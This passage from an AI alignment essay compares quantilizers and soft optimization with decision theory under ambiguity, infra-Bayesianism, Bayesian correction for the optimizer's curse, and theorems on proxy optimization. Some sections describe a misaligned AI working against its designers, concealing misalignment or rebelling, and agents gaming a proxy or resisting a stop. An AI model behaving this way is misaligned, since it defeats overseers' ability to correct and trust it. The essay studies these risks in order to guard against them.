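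Engineers have met the same choice with agents that maximize a quantile of their results, such as the median, instead of the average. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies these agents, which are not quantilizers despite the name. A plan that is best for the median at the start may not be best halfway through. The responses that the paper lists include recomputing the best policy at every step, although the policy that the agent ends up following may not be best overall, and making a resolute choice at the start and never deviating from it.

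Everitt and colleagues, who study agents that see false rewards in some states, also describe a resolute quantilizing agent. It picks one policy at random at the start, giving more weight to policies whose reward comes from many different states, and sticks to it. If at most a few of those states are corrupt, the agent has probably picked a policy whose reward is mostly real. The guarantee is weak in tasks where every policy must spend most of its time in states with little reward.

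### Quantilizing in a world with chance

In most tasks the agent cannot simply choose a sequence of events, because chance also affects what happens. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilization to this case in 2018. Her setting is a *Markov decision process*, in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. Each state has a known reward and a hidden penalty, and the designers know only that the penalty averages at most η over the states that a reference policy visits, with later visits counting for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value of

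average reward − η × max over s of Z(s)/Z₀(s),

where Z(s) is how often the agent visits state s, and Z₀(s) is how often the reference policy does. This is the quantilizer's guarantee with visits to states in place of actions.

The agent cannot reach every mixture of states, so the best policy is no longer a draw from some top fraction. But Kosoy proves in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* that linear programming can find it exactly in polynomial time. The worst hidden penalty falls entirely on the state that the agent visits most often relative to the reference policy.

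If the weight on later visits shrinks by a constant factor per step, the agent can follow a best policy by looking only at its current state. But it must not recompute the policy along the way, because the best policy depends on the starting state, unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process.

An example shows how recomputing causes a preference reversal. Half of the shop's emails are complaints and half are questions about deliveries. Each kind has one unusual reply, which staff send one time in 10. That reply scores 50 for a complaint and 10 for a delivery question, and every other reply scores 0. The hidden cost of the staff's replies averages at most 2.

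- Always sending the unusual replies gives an average score of 30 and a worst-case hidden cost of 20, so the guarantee is 10.
- Always sending the unusual reply to complaints, but copying the staff on delivery questions, gives an average score of 25.5 and the same worst-case cost of 20, so the guarantee is 5.5.

Before it opens an email, the assistant prefers the first plan, because the unusual reply to delivery questions adds to the score without adding to the worst case. When it opens a delivery question, it recomputes, applying the limit of 2 to delivery questions alone. Always sending the unusual reply now guarantees 10 − 20 = −10, and copying the staff guarantees 1 − 2 = −1. So it copies the staff, and ends up following the plan it had rated lower, at 5.5.

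### Testing the money pump on a machine

Elga and Gustafsson's proof covers agents that can rank any two acts. A quantilizer has no such ranking, since it may choose differently when it faces the same options twice. The proof does apply to the maxmin agent whose best policy is to quantilize. That agent rates a $100 bet on a fair coin at 50 and a $100 bet for or against any open claim about the objective at 0, so it prefers the coin, whose odds are known, to either bet on the claim.

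A quantilizer can still lose money for nothing in a simpler way. Suppose two replies in its top tenth are identical except that one includes an unrequested $1 voucher. The quantilizer will sometimes send the voucher, which a full maximizer would never do if its proxy included the cost. But the limit on the quantilizer's choices also caps its average loss. If a trickster's emails cost the shop an average of $1 each when staff answer them, they cost an average of at most $10 each when a 0.1-quantilizer does, provided the trickster treats both alike.

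Resolute choice protects an agent from the money pump, but its critics ask why a person should act on a preference they no longer have. Designers can avoid the question by computing a policy once and installing it, so that the machine never compares keeping the plan with breaking it. A person who wants the same security usually needs outside help, such as a broker who holds a limit order. Elga could reply that this makes the machine reliable without making it rational. That seems right, but designers who want protection from the pump need only reliability, and they have a reason to want it when they choose the policy.

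This defence is limited because a policy fixed in advance handles only the kinds of news that its designers foresaw. An agent will also keep following the policy after they discover a mistake, unless the policy includes stopping when they say so. The defence is less suited to agents that make new plans as they work, which designers often want, because these agents can have the same reversals as people.

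If designers cannot fix the policy, they have to weigh the losses against the guarantee. A single run of Elga and Gustafsson's pump may cost only a dollar. With the 100 actions, full maximization guarantees −100 and the best quantilizer guarantees 80.5, and someone who fears the worst case would give up many dollars to raise the guarantee by 180.5. But the losses can add up, because every copy of a machine plans in the same way. A trickster has to learn how a particular person plans, whereas a trick that works on one copy will work on them all. Avoiding news can also lose much more than a dollar, as it does for the assistant that gives up 80.5. Accepting such losses for protection makes sense only if no consistent rule provides the same protection with smaller losses.

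### Counting the branches not taken

Infra-Bayesianism is a way to choose by the worst case without reversals and without fixing every action in advance. Kosoy developed it with Alex Appel (Filan 2021). A Bayesian learner can expect to do well if one of its hypotheses is true. But an AI agent's environment is the whole world, which includes the agent and is too complex for any hypothesis the agent could compute. The agent may still learn some regularity, such as that every other bit in a sequence is 0. So in infra-Bayesianism a hypothesis is a set of environments, and the agent picks the policy with the best worst case across that set.

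Writing under their usernames, Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, use a coin to show why it is a mistake to update each environment separately. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments. In Copy, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has four policies:

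| Policy | Value in Copy | Value in Reverse Heads | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the other side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best of these is always to say "tails". If the coin then lands heads, an agent that updates the two environments separately learns nothing about which one it is in, because heads was equally likely in both. Either answer might earn 0, and the agent is indifferent between them, although its plan was to say "tails".

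To fix this, we add what the agent would have gained if the coin had landed tails. It would have said "tails", so that gain, multiplied by the ½ chance of tails, is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads.

1. Saying "heads" now is worth ½ × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in Copy and ½ × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads, so its lowest value is 0.25.
2. Saying "tails" now is worth ½ × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in Copy and ½ × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in Reverse Heads, so its lowest value is 0.5.

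The agent says "tails", as planned. Diffractor and Vanessa leave out policies that choose at random, partly because an agent may not have a source of randomness that its environment cannot read. With such a source, the agent could say "tails" three times in four after heads, and always after tails, which guarantees 0.625.

An infra-Bayesian belief therefore attaches a number to each environment, the value secured in branches that did not happen. Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent updating rule in 1993. In the three-colour urn, suppose n balls are black. A bettor who holds black-or-yellow and hears "not yellow" counts 100 × n/90 for black and 100 × (60 − n)/90 for the yellow prize they might have won. These add up to 66.7 whatever n is. Switching to red gives 33.3 plus the same amount for yellow, which is zero if the urn has no yellow balls. Red therefore guarantees only 33.3, and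 the bettor keeps black. Hanany and Klibanoff's bettor also keeps black, but does so by discarding some possible compositions of the urn, whereas this bettor discards none.

The same accounting removes the quantilizer's reason to draw again. Suppose it has drawn the action that scores 90 from its top 20 actions. If it counts the 19 other actions it might have drawn, taking this action completes a policy that guarantees 80.5. A policy of drawing again whenever this action comes up would guarantee only 80.0, because the other actions would become slightly more likely.

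This method gives up Learning Elimination, so a critic can again ask why a payoff that is no longer possible should matter. Some people think it is an advantage to count such payoffs. In counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment, a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it had landed heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. Someone who considers only how the coin actually landed refuses to pay, although before the toss they would have wanted to be a person who pays. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the introduction that the theory's founders now recommend, includes this among the problems that infra-Bayesian agents solve optimally.

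A machine can keep track of the extra number, and its designers can say that they want it to do well by the standard they had before any branch closed. This can be hard in practice because the agent has to know what it would have done, and gained, in every branch it did not take. That is easy with a coin toss, but in a long task with many possible events, it may take as much work as making a complete plan in advance.

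### The designer's rationality and the agent's

A designer can follow the expected-utility rule and still build a machine that does not. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 10% chance that the proxy contains a serious error, which would give the wrongly scored action the highest score. With the 100 actions and a hidden loss of 200, a full maximizer has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) = 80. A quantilizer that samples from the top 20 has an expected value of 0.9 × 90.5 + 0.1 × 80.5 = 89.5. The designer prefers the quantilizer whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. The objections to ambiguity aversion don't apply to this designer, who has a single prior and welcomes new information.

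But a designer with a single prior who could build anything would not build a quantilizer, because under that prior some single action is always at least as good as a random draw. In this example, always taking the action with the second-highest score would be worth 99. So an expected-utility designer would want a quantilizer mainly as a ready-made rule for situations they will never see, when they cannot write their doubts into the objective.

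Designers might also make the agent cautious in a way that fits expected utility. Writers for Forethought, a research organization, have proposed building risk-averse AI systems, so that a misaligned one would be more willing to accept payment for revealing its misalignment than to gamble on rebelling. In a discussion of the proposal, they called quantilizers similar in spirit but different in several ways, including the kind of risk aversion involved. The risk aversion they propose comes from utility that rises by less with each further gain, so it does not conflict with the sure-thing principle.

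In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) model a designer who must decide how far to trust an AI system that may be misaligned. The system chooses which patients to treat. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment works and −1 if it does not, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows how often treatment works in each group of patients, but not how the system's other data predict success. A misaligned system tries to make the result as bad as possible. The designer cannot check individual decisions, but can fix in advance what share of each group the system treats and how informative its data may be.

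In one example, treatment works for 4/9 of patients, so without the system it is best to treat nobody. The designer weights the worst case by 5/8 and the best case by 3/8.

- Suppose the system gets unlimited information and must treat 4/9 of the patients. In the best case it treats exactly the right ones, which is worth 4/9. In the worst case it treats only patients whom the treatment harms, which is worth −4/9. The weighted value is −1/9, which is worse than not using the system.
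- Suppose instead that the data can never identify patients whose chance of success is below 1/3, and the system must treat 1/6 of the patients. The best case is worth 1/6. In the worst case a third of those treated still benefit, so the value is 1/6 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −1/18. The weighted value is 1/36, so the designer uses the system.

Fudenberg and Liang prove that limiting how many patients the system treats never by itself improves the trade-off between the best and worst cases. If the information is unlimited, each unit gained in the best case means losing one in the worst case. Limiting information can improve the trade-off, and the best limits are one-sided. When treatment usually fails in a group, the designer should let the system find the patients who clearly need it, but restrict what it can learn about who would be harmed. As the designer becomes more cautious, they stop relying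 on the system first for groups where treatment nearly always works or nearly always fails, and last for groups where the odds are close to even.

This designer is not an expected-utility maximizer in the usual sense, because the weights on the best and worst cases are not probabilities. But a Bayesian would make the same choices if they believed that, once the limits were set, everything would turn out against them with probability 5/8 and in their favour with probability 3/8. This is Paranoid Perry's belief with probabilities added. It is less strange here than at the urn, because a misaligned system could respond to the designer's limits, whereas an urn's composition does not respond to a bet. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation of caution, that it makes sense when somebody may be working against us, then becomes an argument for it.

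The designer sets the limits only once, so the model does not cover choice over time. Fudenberg and Liang suggest extending it to a designer who watches the results and learns whether the system is aligned. They weight the best and worst cases by the α-maxmin rule, so such a designer might face the same reversals as the bettor at the urn.

The defences of ambiguity aversion carry over to soft optimization to different degrees:

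| Defence | What it implies at the urn | Whether it carries over to soft optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Odds can be known for a bet as a whole | Black-or-yellow has known odds although black alone does not | Yes. The quantilizer's guarantee belongs to the whole policy and not to any action it draws |
| Thin evidence does not justify a single prior | The bettor may keep a range of compositions | Partly. Designers may lack evidence about the objective, but they still need a trusted base distribution and a figure for k |
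| Enlarge the set of priors until it is rectangular | No reversal, but the bettor now prefers red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow | Yes, at no cost, if k is a limit under every objective and the news is only about the objective |
| Count the branches not taken | The bettor keeps black after hearing "not yellow" | Yes. The quantilizer keeps the action it drew, but must know what the other draws would have given |
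| Resolute choice | The bettor keeps black while preferring red | Yes, and more easily than for a person, if designers can fix the policy in advance |
| Incomplete preferences | The bettor may have no ranking of red and black | Partly. A quantilizer has no ranking of acts either, but it can still take an action that is worse for certain than another |
| Suspicion of an opponent | Weak, since nobody is working against the bettor | Stronger if the system may be misaligned, but a random draw does not protect against someone who sees the result and responds |
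| A rule of thumb for limited reasoners | The bettor avoids unknown odds because working out a prior is hard | Yes, for the designer. An expected-utility maximizer can choose a cautious machine without being averse to ambiguity |

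## Averaging over possible objectives instead of holding back

An expected-utility designer would build a quantilizer only if they could not write their doubts about the proxy into the agent's objective. Bayesians think the designer should try harder to write them in. The designer gives the agent a prior over the true objectives that the proxy might stand for, and the agent treats each action's score as evidence about its true value. It takes the action with the highest average true value, given that evidence. Such an agent holds back from a high-scoring action only when it expects another to be worth more.

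### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average. In one of their examples, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by that much on average. The shortfall grows with the number of options, to about 2.5 with 100 and about 3.2 with 1,000, so an agent that compares a great many actions needs the largest correction.

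Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction they call "disciplined skepticism". If true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and errors are independent and normal with a variance of v, then by Gao and colleagues' formula, actions with score s have an average true value of s/(1 + v).

If v is the same for every action, the correction divides every score by the same number, so the agent still takes the top-scoring action but expects less from it. The correction can change the agent's choice only when there is an alternative whose value the agent knows in some other way. If v is 1, for example, an action that scores 10 is worth 5 on average, so a sure 6 is better.

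The ranking can change if some scores are noisier than others. If action A scores 10 with an error variance of 1, and action B scores 20 with an error variance of 9, their corrected values are 10/2 = 5 and 20/10 = 2. The agent chooses A, although B's score is twice as high. An ambiguity-averse agent might make the same choice, but this agent has a single prior and never violates the sure-thing principle.

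A Bayesian may even avoid high scores in general. In the next illustration, most scores have errors with a standard deviation of 1, but a few are faulty and have errors with a standard deviation of 10. The agent cannot see which scores are faulty, but it can infer that a very high score is probably one of them.

| Score | Average true value if 1 score in 100 is faulty | Average true value if 1 score in a million is faulty |
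|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.87 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 0.34 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 3.42 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Among these scores, an agent that expects 1 fault in 100 prefers a score of 4, and an agent that expects 1 in a million prefers a score of 7. Both reject an action that scores 10. This behavior resembles soft optimization but requires neither a base distribution nor a random draw.

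The agent does need to know how common faults are, because a wrong estimate lowers its average result. If it expects 1 in a million when the true rate is 1 in 100, it chooses a score of 7 and gets 0.08 on average instead of 1.87. If it expects 1 in 100 when the true rate is 1 in a million, it gets 2.00 instead of 3.42.

Sometimes we can estimate the prior from the data. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who published a similar analysis a year after Smith and Winkler, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian methods, which estimate the spread of true values from the options' scores. For example, if scores have a variance of 5 and independent errors a variance of 1, true values must have a variance of 4. This works well for the shop's ordinary replies, of which it has thousands. But the two columns of the table hardly differ at a score of 3, so it would take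 a long record of ordinary scores to tell which column is right.

### The prior that a quantilizer answers

Wald's complete-class theorem implies that a sensible cautious policy is also a best policy for some prior. The 100 actions, with scores from 1 to 100 and hidden costs that average at most 2, illustrate such a prior for a quantilizer. Suppose each action's hidden cost is the amount by which its score exceeds 80.5, or zero if it scores less. The top 20 actions then have costs from 0.5 to 19.5, which add up to 200, so the average over all 100 actions is 2.

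Under these costs, each of the top 20 actions has a true value of 80.5 and every other action is worth 80 or less, so no policy can guarantee more than 80.5. Sampling from the top 20 guarantees 80.5, so it is the best cautious policy. It is also one of the best policies for an expected-utility agent who is sure of these costs, since that agent is indifferent among the top 20. Statisticians call a prior of this kind *least favourable* because it minimizes the best expected result an agent can achieve.

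An agent can be indifferent in the same way without being sure of the costs. Suppose it believes that one action has the whole cost of 200, and that the action with score s has a (s − 80.5)/200 chance of being that one. The chance is 9.75% for the top action and 0.25% for the action that scores 81, and the 20 chances add up to 1. Each action's expected cost is again s − 80.5. This agent resembles Soares's Paranoid Perry because the better an action looks, the more the agent suspects it.

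But this agent has no reason to choose at random, because always taking the top action is also worth 80.5 on average. A small change in the probability also breaks the tie. If the chance that the top action carries the cost is 9% instead of 9.75%, that action is worth 82 and the agent takes it every time. The table compares this prior with two others that have the same average cost of 2.

| Where the whole cost of 200 falls | Always take the top action | Sample from the top 20 | Best that an agent with the right prior can do |
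|---|---|---|---|
| On any of the 100 actions, all equally likely | 98 | 88.5 | 98 |
| On one of the top 20, more likely the higher the score | 80.5 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| On the top action for certain | −100 | 80.5 | 99, by always taking the second-best score |

A Bayesian with the right prior does at least as well as the quantilizer in every row, but one who believes the first row when the third is true gets −100. The quantilizer's random draw protects a designer who does not know which row is true, and settling on one prior gives up that protection.

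A Bayesian can have a different reason to vary an agent's actions. Suppose the shop's chain has 20 branches, each with its own copy of the assistant, and the second row is true. If every copy takes the top action, there is a 9.75% chance that every branch gets −100. If each copy takes a different one of the top 20 actions, exactly one branch loses 200, and the average is 90.5 − 200/20 = 80.5 for certain. A risk-averse owner would prefer this. The owner could assign an action to each branch, but random draws would give roughly the same result across many branches without coordination.

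### Armstrong against Demski

The alignment researchers Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski disagreed about whether averaging solves the problem of imperfect objectives. They discussed it in terms of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) addresses cases where designers forbid an agent to do X and it does the nearest thing to X that they did not forbid. Armstrong proposes that the agent treat the ban as information about what its designers want, while allowing for their overconfidence and their tendency to think of only a few cases. An assistant forbidden to close enquiries unread would then infer that opening each one for a second before closing it is probably also wrong. Armstrong claims that no Goodhart problem remains if the agent models all the uncertainty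 properly, including the designers' biases.

Uncertainty about the objective does not in itself justify holding back. Suppose a shop's assistant can divide an hour between making replies quicker and making them friendlier, and there is a 60% chance that the shop values only speed and a 40% chance that it values only friendliness. If value is proportional to time spent, spending the whole hour on speed is worth 0.6 and an even split is worth 0.5. But if value rises with the square root of time, the best plan is to spend 69% of the hour on speed and 31% on friendliness, which is worth 0.72. If a designer knows that neglecting something important does disproportionate harm, they can include that harm in the possible objectives, and an agent that averages over them will then hedge.

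Demski (2019) replied in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that an average of several slightly wrong objectives is itself a slightly wrong objective, so it is unclear why optimizing the average hard should be safer than optimizing any one of them hard. He also argued that giving the true objective a reasonable weight offers little protection. If every objective runs from 0 to 1 and the true one has a weight of 0.4, an action worth 0 under the true objective and 1 under all the others averages 0.6. An action worth 1 under the true objective and 0 under the others averages only 0.4, so the agent chooses the first action. Without further assumptions, the true objective needs a weight above ½ to guarantee that it affects the agent's choice.

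The agent's set may also contain no true objective, in which case Bayesian learning loses its best guarantees. This problem motivates infra-Bayesianism. Demski suggests *calibration* as a partial remedy. If actions with an estimated value above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated agent learns to lower its estimates for them, even if its prior didn't allow for the error. But it can learn this only about kinds of action it has already tried many times.

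Armstrong answered in the comments that he would define human preferences by a procedure that builds them from observations, so the right objective is in the set by construction. He added that the threshold of ½ depends on value being roughly proportional to resources. If the true objective involves steep losses when something important runs out, as in the square-root example, an agent maximizing the average will protect it. Demski agreed that some assumption of this kind is necessary but was reluctant to make one about resources. When a commenter suggested that an uncertain agent would ask its overseer, he replied that at some point further questions would not be worth asking, and the agent would then optimize whatever mixture remained.

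He also mentioned the alternative of multiplying the objectives together, with their weights as exponents. An action worth 0 under any objective then has a product of 0, so an agent using this rule would prefer an action worth 0.5 under every objective to the one with an average of 0.6. Maximizing this product is the same as maximizing the weighted average of the objectives' logarithms, which is the smooth model with a logarithm for φ. So this rule is a form of ambiguity aversion, with possible objectives in place of possible urns.

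Armstrong seems right that an agent that properly accounts for its uncertainty has no need for extra caution, but Demski seems right that this shifts the difficulty to accounting for it properly. Two years earlier, in *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*, Demski had said that a prior over utility functions "only pushed the problem back", and preferred quantilization for its formal guarantee against an adversary with limited power to deceive. A commenter objected that describing the possible adversaries is probably no easier than describing the possible utility functions. This is fair, but the two descriptions can require different amounts of information, because Taylor's guarantee needs a base distribution and an upper limit on the average hidden cost of actions drawn from it, whereas the Bayesian must also specify how that cost is distributed among the actions.

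### Theorems on limiting capability

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much designers would have to tell an agent to make its proxy safe to maximize. In their model, the true reward depends only on outcomes. The agent knows its environment perfectly and maximizes the proxy. They compare it with two benchmarks:

- The *contemporary value* is the best average result of a policy chosen without any information. An untrained robot simply falls over and does no harm, so this value can be reasonably high.
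- The *primordial value* is the best average result of a capable agent that maximizes a reward unrelated to the true one. They expect it to be close to zero, because such an agent would rearrange the world for no good purpose.

They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v between these two values. Let ε be the primordial value plus half of its standard deviation. Let p be the chance that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome with the highest such chance. Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the bits of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

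bits ≥ (1/p) × [ v × log₂(v/ε) + (1 − v) × log₂((1 − v)/(1 − ε)) ].

The part in brackets is a KL divergence, which measures roughly how much information it takes to pick out a safe outcome. Dividing by p accounts for the long list of alternatives the agent needs, since most outcomes on the list will turn out to be impossible. If v is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most 1 bit, so the 100,000 comparisons in the gold-model experiment would be far too few if they were the only source of information.

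Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is too large to be practical, because a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes to describe and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula counts the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, not to describe it in full, and that number is small unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. Lowering ε from one in 100 to one in a million raises the requirement only from 2.3 million to about 9 million bits. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes, but not between them.

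The same limit applies to an agent that replaces each outcome's proxy reward with its average true reward given the proxy. Averaging never makes the agent do worse in this model, but it cannot add information that the proxy lacks. This does not defeat the Bayesian alternative, because the model fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent does not use what it learns as evidence of what people want, whereas a full Bayesian would. People have arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so its present state is evidence of their preferences. By its own prior, a full Bayesian expects to do at least as well as the contemporary value, because it can still follow the uninformed policy and having more information never lowers its expected result. Its safety depends on whether it has the right prior about how the world reflects people's wishes. Marklund and colleagues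 recommend studying agents that go on learning what the designer wants from feedback, questions and the environment.

Their third theorem supports soft optimization. The agent incurs a KL penalty for departing from a base distribution that is uniform over the best uninformed policies, and a higher λ means a weaker penalty. They prove that, however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero let the agent beat the contemporary value. The only condition is that some policies in the base distribution are sometimes really better than others.

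The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. At λ = 0 the agent follows the base distribution. As λ increases from 0, the true value initially rises at a rate proportional to how much it varies among the policies in that distribution, so the first small amount of optimization always helps. Marklund and colleagues call the result Goldilocks' Law. It shows that a suitable proxy and λ exist, but it does not show how a designer could find them or how large the gain would be, and it does not cover every proxy a designer might already have.

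### How a proxy differs from an urn

Ellsberg's bettor cannot change what is in the urn. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth points out that Savage's agent is also uncertain about a state it cannot change, whereas an agent that optimizes a proxy changes the state of the world to raise its score.

He gives an example with two features, x for happiness and y for beauty. Neither can be below 0, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. True value is x + y, but only x is easy to measure, so the proxy is x. Starting from x = 3 and y = 3, an agent that maximizes the proxy moves resources away from beauty until y is 0 and x is 4.25, which lowers true value from 6 to 4.25. From a poorer start, at x = 2 and y = 2, the same agent would raise true value from 4 to 4.25.

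The example illustrates a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Neth builds on. If every feature uses resources and the proxy leaves some features out, maximizing the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimum. Neth adds that this leaves people worse off than they were if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. He finds this condition plausible wherever the status quo is at least somewhat balanced.

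An action that an agent chooses for its high proxy score is therefore much more likely to be scored too high than too low. At the urn, by contrast, the bettor has no more reason to expect black than yellow, so an estimate of 1/3 for black is as likely to be too high as too low. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued that caution makes sense when somebody may be working against us, and here the search for high scores has a similar effect even though nobody intends harm. But a Bayesian has the same reason to mark down high scores, so this supports caution without showing that the caution must be ambiguity aversion.

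The stakes are also lopsided, whereas Ellsberg's bets all have the same two prizes. With the 100 actions, full maximization gains a little if the proxy is right and loses a great deal if the top action hides the whole cost. A Bayesian can handle lopsided stakes easily, given a probability for the hidden cost. But changing that probability by a few percentage points can reverse the choice, and designers are least able to estimate the chance of a serious error in an action nobody has tried.

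Neth also doubts that following the axioms of decision theory would help. An AI system that satisfies them maximizes some utility function, but the axioms don't ensure that it is the right one. He instead suggests chill optimization, in which the agent pursues the best available proxy while things are getting better overall, stops when they get worse, and then looks for a better proxy. The agent needs only a sense of whether things are improving, which is much less than a prior. He admits that harm may appear late or have other causes, and that the agent must let people stop it.

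### A rule in its own right or a stopgap

If a designer had the right prior, soft optimization would add nothing except convenience. In the table of three priors, the quantilizer never beats the well-informed Bayesian, and in one row it falls short by 18.5. Its advantage also shrinks as the designer learns more about the objective. Demski finds it appealing that a designer who is more certain of the objective can safely let a quantilizer optimize harder. A designer with no doubts left would remove the restriction altogether. On this evidence, soft optimization is a stopgap, useful because no one can write down the right prior.

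It may be needed for a long time, though. *AISC team report*, written by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp in 2023, argues that practical agents cannot attain the ideal distribution of beliefs. Priors are hard to specify, the exact calculation may take too much computation, and the best actions usually lie far from those for which designers have data. An agent therefore relies most on its prior for the actions where that prior has the least support. Better reward models will reduce this problem for ordinary actions first.

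People who accept the thin-evidence defence of ambiguity aversion may object to the word "stopgap". In their view, if the evidence supports nothing more precise than a limit on the average hidden cost, there is no correct prior for the quantilizer to stand in for. Even then, the basic rule is maxmin, which may stop recommending a quantilizer once designers learn something about particular actions, as the shop did with its tested reply.
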